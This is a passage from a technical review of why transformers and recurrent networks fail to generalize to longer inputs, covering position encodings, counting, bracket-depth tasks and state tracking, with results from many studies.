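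Most words are predictable from the last few sentences, so a model can have low perplexity without being able to use the whole text. In Ma and colleagues' tests, LM-Infinite, which discards part of the input, kept perplexity low but often failed to find a password hidden in a long text. ReRoPE did well on both tests.

Keeping rotary angles within the trained range is not enough for a model to carry out a procedure on a longer input. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) notes that extending the context of rotary models does not necessarily help on algorithmic tasks. *Jet-Long* (2026) lists attention dilution as a separate cause of failure, and moving positions back into range does not reduce the number of tokens competing for attention.

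### Random position IDs

A network can also see large position IDs during training without seeing long texts. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 1 to 40 tokens (*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, 2023). For a sequence of n tokens, they drew n different integers between 1 and 2,048 and assigned them in ascending order as position IDs. A sequence of four tokens might have the IDs 12, 340, 341 and 1,907. During testing, they drew IDs from the same range for sequences of 41 to 500 tokens, so no ID was new to the network.

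In an experiment with 6,000 models and 15 tasks, random IDs raised accuracy on the longer sequences by an average of 12 percentage points. The table shows some results for rotary encoding and an older relative encoding, both of which give the network the distance between two tokens. Each figure comes from the best of 30 training runs and is averaged over all the test lengths.

| Task | Chance | Relative | Relative, random IDs | Rotary | Rotary, random IDs |
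|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the letter missing from a copy | 50% | 54.0% | 100% | 56.5% | 88.7% |
| Sort letters | 20% | 91.9% | 100% | 30.6% | 99.6% |
| Reverse a string | 50% | 58.3% | 95.1% | 51.9% | 69.9% |
| Add binary numbers | 50% | 54.3% | 64.5% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| Simple modular arithmetic | 20% | 21.8% | 28.1% | 21.6% | 25.5% |
| Parity | 50% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 51.3% | 52.3% |

Random IDs helped most on tasks where the network has to find or compare particular tokens. They helped little with parity, where the network has to decide whether a letter occurs an even or odd number of times, or with modular arithmetic, where it has to combine every number in the input. Sorting doesn't fit neatly into either group, because a letter's place in the output depends on how many smaller letters there are.

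Parity doesn't depend on the order of the letters, so the task needs no position signal. Its state has only two values, even and odd, and both occur in the shortest training strings. Unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar values of that state therefore can't explain the failure on parity. But a network might find the parity by first counting the letters, and the count would then leave its trained range on longer strings. Ruoss and colleagues say they isolated only one cause of failure, and they mention attention spreading over more tokens as another.

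Random IDs also leave a difference in spacing between long and short sequences. Neighbouring IDs are about 50 apart on average in a 40-token sequence but only about 4 apart in a 500-token one. Small gaps occur in training, but rarely throughout a whole sequence. This unusual spacing could partly explain the remaining errors.

Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) extended the idea to fractional positions in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*. They drew positions from a continuous range and reported better length generalization. The method works with sinusoidal encoding, rotary encoding and ALiBi.

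### Counting with familiar position IDs

Counting experiments can separate the position signal from the state more clearly, because the experimenter controls both. As described earlier, Chang and Bisk started the position IDs at a random value but kept them consecutive, because fully random IDs worked much worse. This is probably because consecutive IDs let the network calculate a count by subtraction. In a string of identical letters, a token whose ID is 29 higher than the first token's must be the 30th letter. With fully random IDs, the difference is almost useless for finding the count.

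The experiments included two tasks not yet described. In the helper-letter task, the network learned to count one letter up to the full test range and a second letter only up to the smaller training limit, then had to count the second letter beyond that limit. In modular counting, it reported the count modulo 10, so the answers started again after every tenth letter. The table shows accuracy beyond the trained range for the best of five four-layer networks. "Scalar" means an encoding that stores the position in a single dimension of the token's vector.

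| Task | No encoding | Sinusoidal | Learned | Rotary | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper letter | 100% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Larger counts, with a starting number | 46.1% | 48.6% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 83.8% |
| Modular counting | 11.8% | 100% | 100% | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| Selective counting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.5% | 98.2% |

Networks can succeed at modular counting on longer strings when the position IDs are familiar from training. In networks with learned or sinusoidal position vectors, the internal states form ten clusters by the last digit of the position ID. Chang and Bisk conclude that the network compares the current token's cluster with the first token's and calculates the count modulo 10 from the difference. The ten clusters and the ten answers all occur in training, so a longer string requires no new state.

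Networks with rotary or no position encoding couldn't learn modular counting even on the training strings, because an average over identical letters is the same however many there are, and rotary encoding changes only the weights in that average. After a distinct start token was added, both scored 100% on training lengths. On longer strings, the four-layer networks reached only 41.6% with rotary encoding and 8.6% with no encoding.

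Familiar IDs were not enough for larger counts. With learned or sinusoidal vectors, even the best networks failed about half the time, and median accuracy over five runs was 26.6% with learned vectors and 36.7% with sinusoidal ones. Chang and Bisk attribute this to unfamiliar counts, which they treat as a separate problem from unfamiliar positions. The helper-letter results support this explanation, since a network without position encoding reached 100% accuracy after practising the larger counts on another letter, compared with 46.1% without that practice. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because counting the helper letter further requires longer strings, so the network also practised attending over longer distances.

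The main test also includes distances between tokens that never occur in training. A random start exposes the network to every position ID during training, but two tokens in a training string are never more than about 50 places apart. The random start has no effect on rotary encoding, where only distances affect the scores, so the rotary network was tested on angles absent from training. Of its 64 dimension pairs, 49 would not complete a turn within 50 tokens, given 128 dimensions per head and the usual constant of 10,000. The network still scored 98.9% on counts up to 100, so unseen angles alone need not make a network fail.

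Its success was limited, however. Chang and Bisk trained more networks with rotary position embeddings on counts up to 25 and tested them on counts up to 50, 100 and 200. Accuracy beyond the trained range was 84.3%, 30.9% and 11.4%, or about 21, 23 and 20 correct counts past 25. If the correct answers came mostly just after 25, these networks could count to nearly twice the trained range and little further, regardless of test length.

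Rotary encoding was the weakest on selective counting for a related reason. To count one letter among others, an attention head should give every copy of that letter the same weight, regardless of position. Chang and Bisk measured how much the attention scores changed when the same letters appeared at other positions, and the changes were largest with rotary encoding. A signal that helps a network measure the length of a uniform string can therefore interfere with tasks that require the network to ignore position.

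Recurrent networks don't need position IDs because they process one token at a time and update a running state with the same weights at every step. Two older designs, the simple recurrent network and the LSTM, reached 100% on the larger counts with one layer, and the LSTM also scored 100% on every other variant. Newer designs, which restrict the state update so that training can run in parallel, were less reliable. With four layers, the best runs of Mamba and RWKV scored 97.5% and 93.8% on the larger counts but only 16.6% and 12.8% on modular counting. Since neither uses position IDs, unfamiliar IDs can't explain these failures.

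Position interpolation could show whether the rotary counting network gets its count from distances. Halving all the positions in a string of 80 letters, without retraining the network, would bring every distance within the trained range. The network should then output about 40 if it uses the distance to the first letter, but still output 80 if it counts the letters independently of their positions. Unrelated outputs could be caused by the half steps between positions, so the same edit on a string of 40 letters would be a necessary control.

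## Bracket depth beyond the trained nesting

Bracket depth is easier to separate from position than the count in a string of identical letters, because depth falls as well as rises.

Researchers usually study depth with Dyck languages, the sets of strings in which every closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open and nothing stays open at the end. The depth after t tokens is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Dyck-k has k kinds of bracket, and a second number often limits the depth, so strings in Dyck-(20,10) use 20 kinds and never have more than 10 brackets open at once. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao et al., 2021) argues that a depth limit suits natural language, where clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep.

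Most experiments test whether a network can predict which tokens may come next. A network could instead judge whether a whole string is valid, but this requires invalid examples, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that examples that rule out shortcuts are difficult to design. Below the depth limit, any opening bracket may come next, but at most one kind of closing bracket can. The table goes through one string token by token.

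| Position t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | [ | ] | { | ( | ) | } | ) |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Depth divided by t | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Closing bracket allowed next | ) | ] | ) | } | ) | } | ) | none |

### How two layers can match brackets

A conventional program would solve this task with a stack, a list of the open brackets in order. A transformer doesn't have to store the stack because the brackets are still in the text. It only needs the current depth, which tells it where to look. Yao and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for any fixed depth limit. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, describe a simple version of the construction:

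1. The first attention layer gives every token so far the same weight. Opening brackets have a value of +1 and closing brackets −1, so the output at position t is the depth divided by t.
2. The MLP turns this number into a vector for the depth, with perpendicular vectors for different depths.
3. The second attention layer compares the current depth vector with those of earlier opening brackets and selects the latest one with the same depth.

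After the sixth token in the table, the depth is 2. The square and curly brackets both opened at depth 2, but the curly one opened more recently, so the next closing bracket must be curly.

An untrained depth causes problems at the second step, where the MLP must in effect multiply the average by the position, as with a count stored as a fraction. An average of 0.33 means depth 1 at position 3 but depth 2 at position 6. At position 30, a depth of 12 gives an average of 0.4, the same as a depth of 4 at position 10. Training to depth 10 may have included both the average of 0.4 and position 30 many times, but never together.

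An MLP can only approximate this product, and training fits the approximation only to combinations that occur in the training data. If the MLP learned a separate vector for each depth up to 10, it has none for 11. If it learned a smoother rule, it may produce a vector for 11 that is too close to those for neighbouring depths. Longer strings make the task harder at any depth because the gaps between the averages shrink.

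The architecture doesn't impose a limit at the trained depth. According to Yao and colleagues, the two-layer construction also works for unlimited depth under additional assumptions, such as giving the network the input's length. They also describe another construction that needs one more layer than the maximum depth. Each layer pairs off the innermost remaining brackets, so in the table's string, the first layer would remove the square pair and the inner round pair, the second the curly pair, and the third the outer round pair. A network that worked this way would have no depth vectors, and its number of layers would limit the depth it could handle, so two-layer networks that handle depth 10 must use another method.

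Something like the first step also occurs in models trained on real code. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python with most weights fixed at zero, which made individual connections easier to trace. One model had to decide whether to close a flat list or a nested one. An attention head averaged a signal for opening brackets over the context, and a later head applied a threshold to the average. The researchers predicted that a longer list would lower the average and make a nested list look flat. The model did fail on longer nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The cause here is length, since the lists did not need to be nested more deeply than before.

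### Testing length and depth separately

In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained LSTMs and small transformers on strings of 2 to 50 brackets. One experiment left nesting depth unrestricted, and another capped it at 10 in both training and test strings. The table shows the results for two kinds of bracket. A string counts as correct only if the network correctly predicts the allowed next tokens at every position.

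| Test strings | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 2–50 tokens, any depth | 99.5% | 95.1% |
| 52–100 tokens, any depth | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| 2–50 tokens, depth up to 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 52–100 tokens, depth up to 10 | 99.6% | 92.1% |
| 102–150 tokens, depth up to 10 | 96.0% | 36.3% |

Longer random strings tend to nest more deeply, so the second row tests length and depth together. Limiting the depth removes nearly all of the LSTM's errors at 52 to 100 tokens, which suggests that depth was its main problem. The transformer also improves, but fails on even longer strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that untrained position signals may be responsible, and Yao and colleagues' experiments support this. Their transformers did not generalize well to longer strings of limited depth with learned or sinusoidal position vectors, but accuracy was nearly perfect when position t in a string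 of length n was encoded as the single number t/n.

A distinct start token also matters. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) found that on long strings with two kinds of bracket, transformers with this token reached 58.82%, while those without it broke down completely.

To isolate the effect of depth, Bhattamishra and colleagues kept all strings between 2 and 100 tokens long. They trained the models on depths up to 15 and tested them on depths 16 to 20. Accuracy fell gradually with each additional level, and the transformers did somewhat better than the LSTMs. A network with a separate, unrelated code for each depth from 1 to 15 should fail at depth 16, particularly because one wrong prediction makes the whole string count as wrong.

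In a recurrent network, crowding is one possible reason for a gradual decline, because the network has to store the whole stack in its state. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe how a network could store a stack of two kinds of bracket as a single number:

v = a₁/4 + a₂/4² + … + a_d/4^d,

where aᵢ is 1 or 3 depending on the kind of the i-th bracket from the top. Two stacks that differ only in the bottom bracket differ by 2/4^d. This is about 0.000002 at depth 10 and a million times smaller at depth 20. A standard 32-bit number can't reliably hold such differences beyond about 13 levels. This is a theoretical construction, and Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the mechanism in their trained LSTMs is unclear. Probes did recover the depth and the top ten stack entries from LSTMs, the latter even on longer strings, but the researchers did not report probes beyond the trained depth.

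### Transformers at depths they never saw

Friedman and colleagues examined the internal representations of transformers at untrained depths. Their networks had two layers, one attention head per layer and vectors of only 32 numbers. They trained on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10) and took four kinds of test:

- strings with a bracket pattern from training but different kinds of bracket
- strings of up to 32 tokens with new patterns
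- longer strings with new patterns
- strings from Dyck-(20,20) that reached a depth of at least 10.

The networks had to choose the right kind of closing bracket at least ten positions after the opening one, and guessing would be right 5% of the time. They reached perfect accuracy on familiar patterns and nearly perfect accuracy on new ones, but only about 75% on the deep strings. The 75% includes predictions at shallow depths, which every deep string passes through, so it doesn't measure accuracy at new depths alone. When the researchers separated the predictions by depth, the networks still did well at depths 11 and 12.

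The internal computation resembled the two-layer construction. The first layer spread its attention broadly, with extra weight on the start token, and gave opening and closing brackets opposite values. In the second layer, the direction of the vectors that attention compares depended mainly on depth, and their length grew with position, which helps the head select the most recent bracket at the right depth. Another component separated odd depths from even ones, which is useful because there is always an even number of tokens between a bracket and its partner.

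That component may also explain some of the errors. In deep strings, the networks sometimes chose the wrong bracket even at trained depths, and when they did, they typically attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low. GPT-J makes similar errors when adding numbers, giving answers that are off by exactly 10.

At depths beyond 10, the vectors appeared roughly where an extension of the trained pattern would put them, but closer together. This is the most direct sign of crowding at new depths, although it comes from inspecting plots, not measuring distances. Friedman and colleagues also give another possible explanation, which is that they chose the plotted directions using training strings, which contain only shallow depths. If the network separates depths 11 to 20 along other directions, the plot would not show it. Measuring distances between the full vectors would show whether they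 are actually crowded.

The attention weights provide some evidence that doesn't depend on those plots. Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention with a version that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token. This changed almost nothing on strings within the trained depth. On deeper strings, it slightly improved accuracy, especially at the greatest depths and where the highest-scoring token was already the right one. For example, if the right bracket is square and receives a weight of 0.3, while two curly brackets receive 0.2 each, the curly brackets contribute more in total and can produce the wrong answer even though the square bracket has the highest weight.

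Crowding would cause this kind of spread, because brackets at nearby depths would score almost as high as the right one. Having more competing tokens could also cause it. Since the improvement was slight, most of the errors must have another cause, such as a higher score for a bracket at the wrong depth.

### Why simplified descriptions mislead

Friedman and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a simplified description of a network predicts its behaviour on new inputs. They reduced the vectors that the second layer compares to the few dimensions that captured the most variation in the training strings. With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but their predictions diverged on new patterns and depths. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

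They also sorted the vectors into 16 clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. The centres came from training strings, so a vector for depth 14 has to be replaced by the centre for some shallower depth. Someone who studied only this simplified network would conclude that the original did not represent new depths, even if it did. The version with all its attention on one token is slightly better than the original at new depths, so someone who studied only that version would overestimate the original.

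The gap was less consistent in a more realistic setting. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. On more deeply nested Java, the simplified versions matched the originals about as well as they did at the trained depths. They suggest that in human-written code, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so the model depends less on exact depth.

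### Depth, distance and the open bracket

Friedman and colleagues' plots show that depth is present in the vectors, but not that the network depends on it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used interventions to test for this dependence. They trained similar two-layer networks on Dyck-(20,10), with vectors of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. The networks matched distant brackets with 98.2% to 100% accuracy.

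The researchers looked for three things: the depth, the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms, and the stack top, which is the most recent bracket still open. In the main network, a depth probe's readings correlated with the true depth at 0.67, and a distance probe's readings correlated with the true distance at 0.35. A third probe always correctly identified the kind of bracket at the stack top. The second attention layer also put about 98% or more of its weight on that bracket.

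In four networks trained on harder versions of the task, blocking attention to the stack top reduced accuracy by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 for blocking attention to a random token. Removing the depth direction from their residual streams had no effect. In the main network, removing two directions associated with distance also had no effect, while removing two random directions reduced accuracy by 0.197. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the networks rely far more on attention to the stack top than on the depth and distance that probes can decode.

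Depth may still matter, because the network must compute where to attend. The probes read the output of the last layer, where attention has already used depth to retrieve the open bracket. When the researchers instead removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys of the second attention layer, the attention weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They give no comparison with random directions for this edit, and the largest version removed 32 directions from a 64-dimensional network, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. But the drop is consistent with the two-layer construction, in which depth matters only for directing attention.

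In one of their tests, the researchers took a network trained on depths up to 10, fitted a depth probe on strings no deeper than 4, and tested the probe on strings that reached at least 8. The correlation fell to 0.38 and R² to −1.00, which is worse than always guessing the average. Only the probe was outside its trained range, and the network was still at least 99.4% accurate on these strings. Without the accuracy figures, the probe's failure could easily have been mistaken for a collapse of the network's depth code.

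In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) found that bracket depth could be read from even smaller, single-layer networks. They used strings with one kind of bracket and strings that mix two, four or six kinds. Each kind is balanced separately, so "[(])" is allowed and the network needs a separate counter for each kind. Linear probes read the counters well, and much better than they predicted shuffled values.

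The probes were more accurate when there were more kinds of bracket, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to each counter changing less often. Another possible reason is that when six counters share at most 50 tokens, each usually stays small, so there are fewer values to distinguish. All the strings came from the training data, and the team made no causal interventions, so the results don't show what happens to the counters at greater depths.

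### Giving the network a stack record

If the depth code is the weak point, a network with an explicit record of nesting should do better on deeper strings. *Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds such a record into the attention layers, with one number for each token so far. A new token starts at 0. The network can then merge it with an earlier group of tokens, and every merge adds 1 to each token's number in the combined group.

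In the sentence "The dog is happy", the first two words form a group, so after "is" the record is 1, 1, 0. "Happy" merges with "is", and that pair then merges with "The dog", which gives 2, 2, 2, 2. The network converts each number into a learned vector and adds it to the token's key, so attention can favour or skip tokens according to their place in the structure.

If each closing bracket merges with its partner, every bracket still open stays at 0, whether there are 3 or 30. The network can then find the next closing bracket's partner by looking for the most recent opening bracket with a 0. Unlike a depth counter, this record requires no new values at greater depths.

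Murty and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on 100,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10) and tested whether they chose the right closing bracket in strings nested 15 to 50 deep. They also tested closing brackets far from their matching opening brackets.

| Test | Standard transformer | With Pushdown Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 15–50 | 40.6% | 68.3% |
| Partner 50 tokens away | 90.0% | 96.5% |
| Partner 100 tokens away | 81.0% | 88.0% |
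| Partner 200 tokens away | 40.6% | 61.2% |
| Partner 300 tokens away | 14.1% | 42.9% |

The standard transformer also learned to predict the merges during training, so the extra supervision alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the gain at greater depths may not come from a better depth code, because accuracy improved by a similar amount when matching brackets were 200 or 300 tokens apart, and deeply nested strings tend to contain such distant pairs. The new layers also change what attention can do, whereas a clean test would replace only the faulty depth vector. Nearly a third of the deep predictions were still wrong, perhaps because the network maintains the record itself and can make a wrong merge. Training also requires strings with the correct structure marked.

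### Unlearned or crowded depths

The experiments fit crowded depth codes better than missing ones. Friedman and colleagues' networks succeeded one or two levels past the trained limit, and the performance of Bhattamishra and colleagues' networks declined level by level. But an average over several networks could decline gradually even if each one failed abruptly, as long as some training runs extended the code further than others. Bhattamishra and colleagues averaged the five best configurations, so this could explain the gradual decline they found.

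None of these studies measured whether the full vectors for depths 11 and 12 are closer together than those for 9 and 10. Nor did any replace the vector for an untrained depth with a well-separated one and check whether the network then selected the right bracket. The replacement experiment would be fairly simple in a two-layer network, but it would have to change the depth vectors of both the current token and the matching opening bracket, because attention depends on their agreement.

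Most of the evidence also comes from networks with one or two layers and vectors of at most a few hundred numbers. Such networks have little room for separate depth vectors and few layers to correct a poor one. Larger models might keep more depths apart, or use the kinds of contextual clues that Friedman and colleagues suspect models use in Java. Gao and colleagues' models learned from real code, but their test varied the length of the lists, not the depth.

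## Whether fixed-depth transformers learn a reusable update rule

A transformer can match brackets by looking up the open bracket in the text instead of carrying a stack forward. It might likewise compute a count or an arrangement of objects afresh from all the tokens at every position, without using one state to produce the next. Such a network has no running state that could become distorted. Its procedure for combining tokens fails on longer inputs because training fitted it only to the lengths in the data.

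### One step at a time or in a tree

Suppose objects A, B and C start in places 1, 2 and 3, and four swaps follow.

| | Start | Swap 1 | Swap 2 | Swap 3 | Swap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places exchanged | | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Arrangement afterwards | ABC | BAC | BCA | ACB | CAB |

A sequential procedure moves through the table from left to right. It computes each state from the previous one and the latest input:

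sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ).

The update rule f is the same at every step, so a network that had learned it could apply it to the 80th swap just as it does to the fourth.

A tree procedure combines neighbouring swaps first. Together, swaps 1 and 2 move the object in place 1 to place 3, the one in place 2 to place 1, and the one in place 3 to place 2. Swaps 3 and 4 happen to have the same joint effect. Applying that effect twice turns ABC into CAB. The procedure never needs the arrangement after three swaps, because it stores swaps 3 and 4 as a single rearrangement that can be applied to objects in any order.

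A transformer's limited depth favors combining swaps in a tree over applying them one at a time. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that each new state in a sequential procedure must lie in a deeper layer than the one before, until the layers run out. A 12-layer network that used one layer per swap could handle about 12 swaps. In a tree, each layer doubles the length of the combined segments, so seven layers are enough for 100 swaps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that transformers can track any finite-state system this way, with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of the sequence length.

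A network that combines swaps in a tree can still be limited to the lengths it was trained on. If it trains on up to 50 swaps, it needs six levels, which cover 64. Training never requires a seventh, and because each transformer layer has its own weights, the network can't simply reuse the sixth. Applying the same combining operation at every level can avoid this problem. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes a model that does this. After training on sequences of 4 to 18 rearrangements of five objects, the model kept a low error rate on much longer sequences, in tests of up to 180 rearrangements, and did better than GPT-2 and Mamba.

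### Two procedures in trained networks

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for these procedures in language models they trained to track rearrangements of three or five objects. Their main model, the 12-layer Pythia-160M, read sequences of 100 rearrangements and reported the arrangement after each one. Three objects have 6 possible arrangements and five have 120, so every possible state occurs in training and a longer sequence can't produce a new one.

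A linear probe was fitted at each layer to decode the current arrangement. With a sequential procedure, each layer would make the state readable for one more step, while with a tree, each layer would double the number of steps. The probes' accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected for a tree.

In the activation-patching experiments, the researchers changed only the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations in one layer, from the start of the sequence up to some position. If a model combines the steps in a tree, information about the first step moves about twice as far along the sequence with each layer, so recovering the original answer by patching a later layer should require restoring a much longer stretch. The models followed this pattern, and the researchers found no evidence of step-by-step updating.

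Some models added a parity shortcut. Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes, and the parity of a whole sequence depends only on how many odd rearrangements it contains. In these models, a probe could read the parity of the state in an early layer, well before it could read the arrangement itself. Early attention heads also gave more weight to the odd rearrangements. Restoring activations in the middle layers could recover part of the original answer but with the wrong parity, so the model had computed parity separately from the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues call this the parity-associative procedure, and they call the plain tree the associative procedure.

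Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the training length, then failed abruptly. The associative models generally got further. In the parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct at lengths where the arrangement was already wrong. The team also trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences. All five mastered 25 steps, but only the two associative models progressed to 50. Since that stage included training on 50 steps, the result is little evidence of how the models handle untrained lengths.

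Two Pythia models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different procedures, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how far a model generalizes. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) leaves open the question of when training favours algebraic shortcuts over sequential or tree-like composition.

A network that implements a tree must show these patterns, but they don't prove that this network implements one exactly, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They do show that a state can be readable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't compute it by updating the previous state. The network represents the arrangement at every position because it has to report it there, but it apparently doesn't use the finished state at step 60 to compute the one at step 61.

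### When only part of the state is computed

A transformer that has no update rule for parity may instead count the ones in the string, and that count can fall outside the range seen in training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings in which ones and zeros were equally likely, then tested them on strings with other proportions of ones. A 100-digit string with equally likely digits almost always has between 35 and 65 ones, so a string with 90 ones is unusual even though it is no longer than the others. The transformers' accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half, and they did worst on counts that were rare or absent in training. An LSTM, which can flip a stored bit each time it reads a one, remained perfectly accurate. For parity, then, the lack of an update rule and a count outside the trained range can both be part of the explanation for the failure.

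Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found networks that compute only part of the state even within the trained lengths. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 100 rearrangements of four objects, which have 24 possible arrangements. After five million training updates, it tracked the exact arrangement for only the first 9 steps. From step 17 onwards, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time. When the parity was right, it chose the right arrangement only 8.28% of the time, about what guessing among the 12 arrangements with that parity would achieve.

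In similar networks, shuffling the steps barely changed the predictions beyond the point where exact tracking ended. The arrangement, unlike its parity, depends on the order of the steps, so these networks can't have been updating an arrangement beyond that point. In a related task, Zhang and Li's probes could identify a state's class but could hardly distinguish states within the same class. This happened at trained lengths, probably because the network never computed what distinguishes those states, although the result looks like collapse.

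### The amount of data each length requires

If one update rule serves every position, longer training sequences should help, because each one contains more examples of the rule. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, the Qualcomm study that linked sharing across lengths to length generalization, measured how much data different networks need to learn to add a sequence of integers modulo m, a task whose state has m possible values. For each setting, the measure was the smallest training set found from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task.

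The table compares a six-layer transformer with a one-layer LSTM on reporting the running sum at every token. All the training and test sequences in a column have the same length.

| Network and modulus | Length 5 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, modulo 2 | 16 | 121 | 644 | 1,200 |
| LSTM, modulo 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Transformer, modulo 5 | 528 | 3,900 | 9,200 | 20,800 |
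| LSTM, modulo 5 | 95 | 70 | 39 | 31 |
| Transformer, modulo 20 | 2,600 | 21,900 | 85,300 | not learned |
| LSTM, modulo 20 | 798 | 672 | 652 | 798 |

The amount of data the transformer needs rises steeply with both sequence length and the number of states. The LSTM also needs more data when there are more states, but for modulo 5 it needs fewer sequences as they get longer. We would expect this if each extra token gave the LSTM another example of the same rule, while the transformer had to learn something new for later positions.

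The gap was also wide when the networks were trained to predict only the final answer. With lengths from 2 to 10 mixed together, the transformer needed 549 strings to learn parity, more than a quarter of the 2,044 that exist. With lengths up to 20, it didn't learn parity at all, whereas the LSTM needed only 64 strings. But the LSTM couldn't learn addition modulo 5 at those lengths.

To test whether a network shares its solution across lengths, the researchers compared the data for separate models with the data for one joint model:

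κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint,

where Nₙ is the number of sequences needed to learn length n alone, and N_joint is the number needed to learn all lengths up to L together. If nine lengths require 100 sequences each and a joint model also requires 900, κ is 1 and learning them together saves nothing. If the joint model requires only 100, κ is 9.

For the transformer, κ was about 1 or lower in every format. It was 0.28 when the network wrote out the partial sums as text after the input, meaning that one model for all lengths needed over three times as much data as separate models combined. κ was far above 1 for the LSTM and a dense state-space model (a recurrent network that multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on each input) when they output the running sum at every token. Mamba's κ was somewhat higher than the transformer's in two of the three formats, but much lower than that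 of these recurrent networks. Results were similar for rearrangements of five objects.

A low κ is only indirect evidence of separate solutions, because it compares amounts of data, not the computations inside the networks. When a transformer outputs the sum at every token, later tokens can't affect earlier outputs, so a network that handles 20 tokens also handles every shorter length. Yet for modulo 5, the transformer needed 2 million sequences when the lengths were mixed, over 200 times as many as for length 20 alone. Only one in 19 sequences in the mixture has the full length, which might explain a factor of about 19. The rest of the increase may come from difficulties in training rather than from learning separate solutions.

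The study also tested sequences twice as long as the longest in training. The transformers scored close to chance in every format, while both recurrent networks were perfect or nearly so for moderate moduli when they reported every sum. However, the transformer followed the GPT-2 design, which learns a vector for each position, so half the positions in the longer sequences were probably untrained. The rise in data requirements at trained lengths is stronger evidence that the transformer lacks a reusable rule, because it doesn't involve untrained positions.

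### Larger and pretrained models

Making a transformer larger doesn't seem to be enough for it to learn a reusable update rule. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on sequences of up to 16 rearrangements of five objects. On sequences of 256 rearrangements, their average accuracy was 18 to 22%, about the 20% expected from guessing. The best versions that applied a block of layers once per step, and were trained to match each pass to one step, scored 100%.

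Another reason pretrained models may not keep a running state is that the text already names the objects. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions of seven boxes, then instructions to add, remove or move objects, then a question about one box. At the last token, probes could tell whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%), but probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%). The model seems to gather the relevant information when it reaches the question, instead of updating all the boxes as it reads. If it worked through the changes layer by layer, the box's earlier contents would become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they didn't.

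Dai and Fan's insertion experiment provides some evidence for a reusable update rule, because gpt-oss-20b usually continued from the inserted count. But the model could have combined that count with a count of the new letters in one operation, as in a tree-structured computation, instead of updating the count after each letter.

### Distortion as a symptom

If a network's procedure works only at the trained lengths, an unusual state at length 80 may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. A tree with six levels would combine only the last 64 of 80 swaps, which could produce a normal representation of the wrong arrangement. If the layers blended several incomplete results, the state could lie far from any that occurred in training. If the network could compute only the parity, all arrangements with the same parity would have similar representations. Probes and distance measurements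 would show a wrong state in the first case, an unfamiliar one in the second and a collapsed one in the third, although the same missing computation caused all three.

A transformer that combines segments in a tree could still fail because of its representations. Each level takes as input the segment codes produced by the level below, so a distorted code could make the combining operation produce a wrong result even if the operation itself is reusable.

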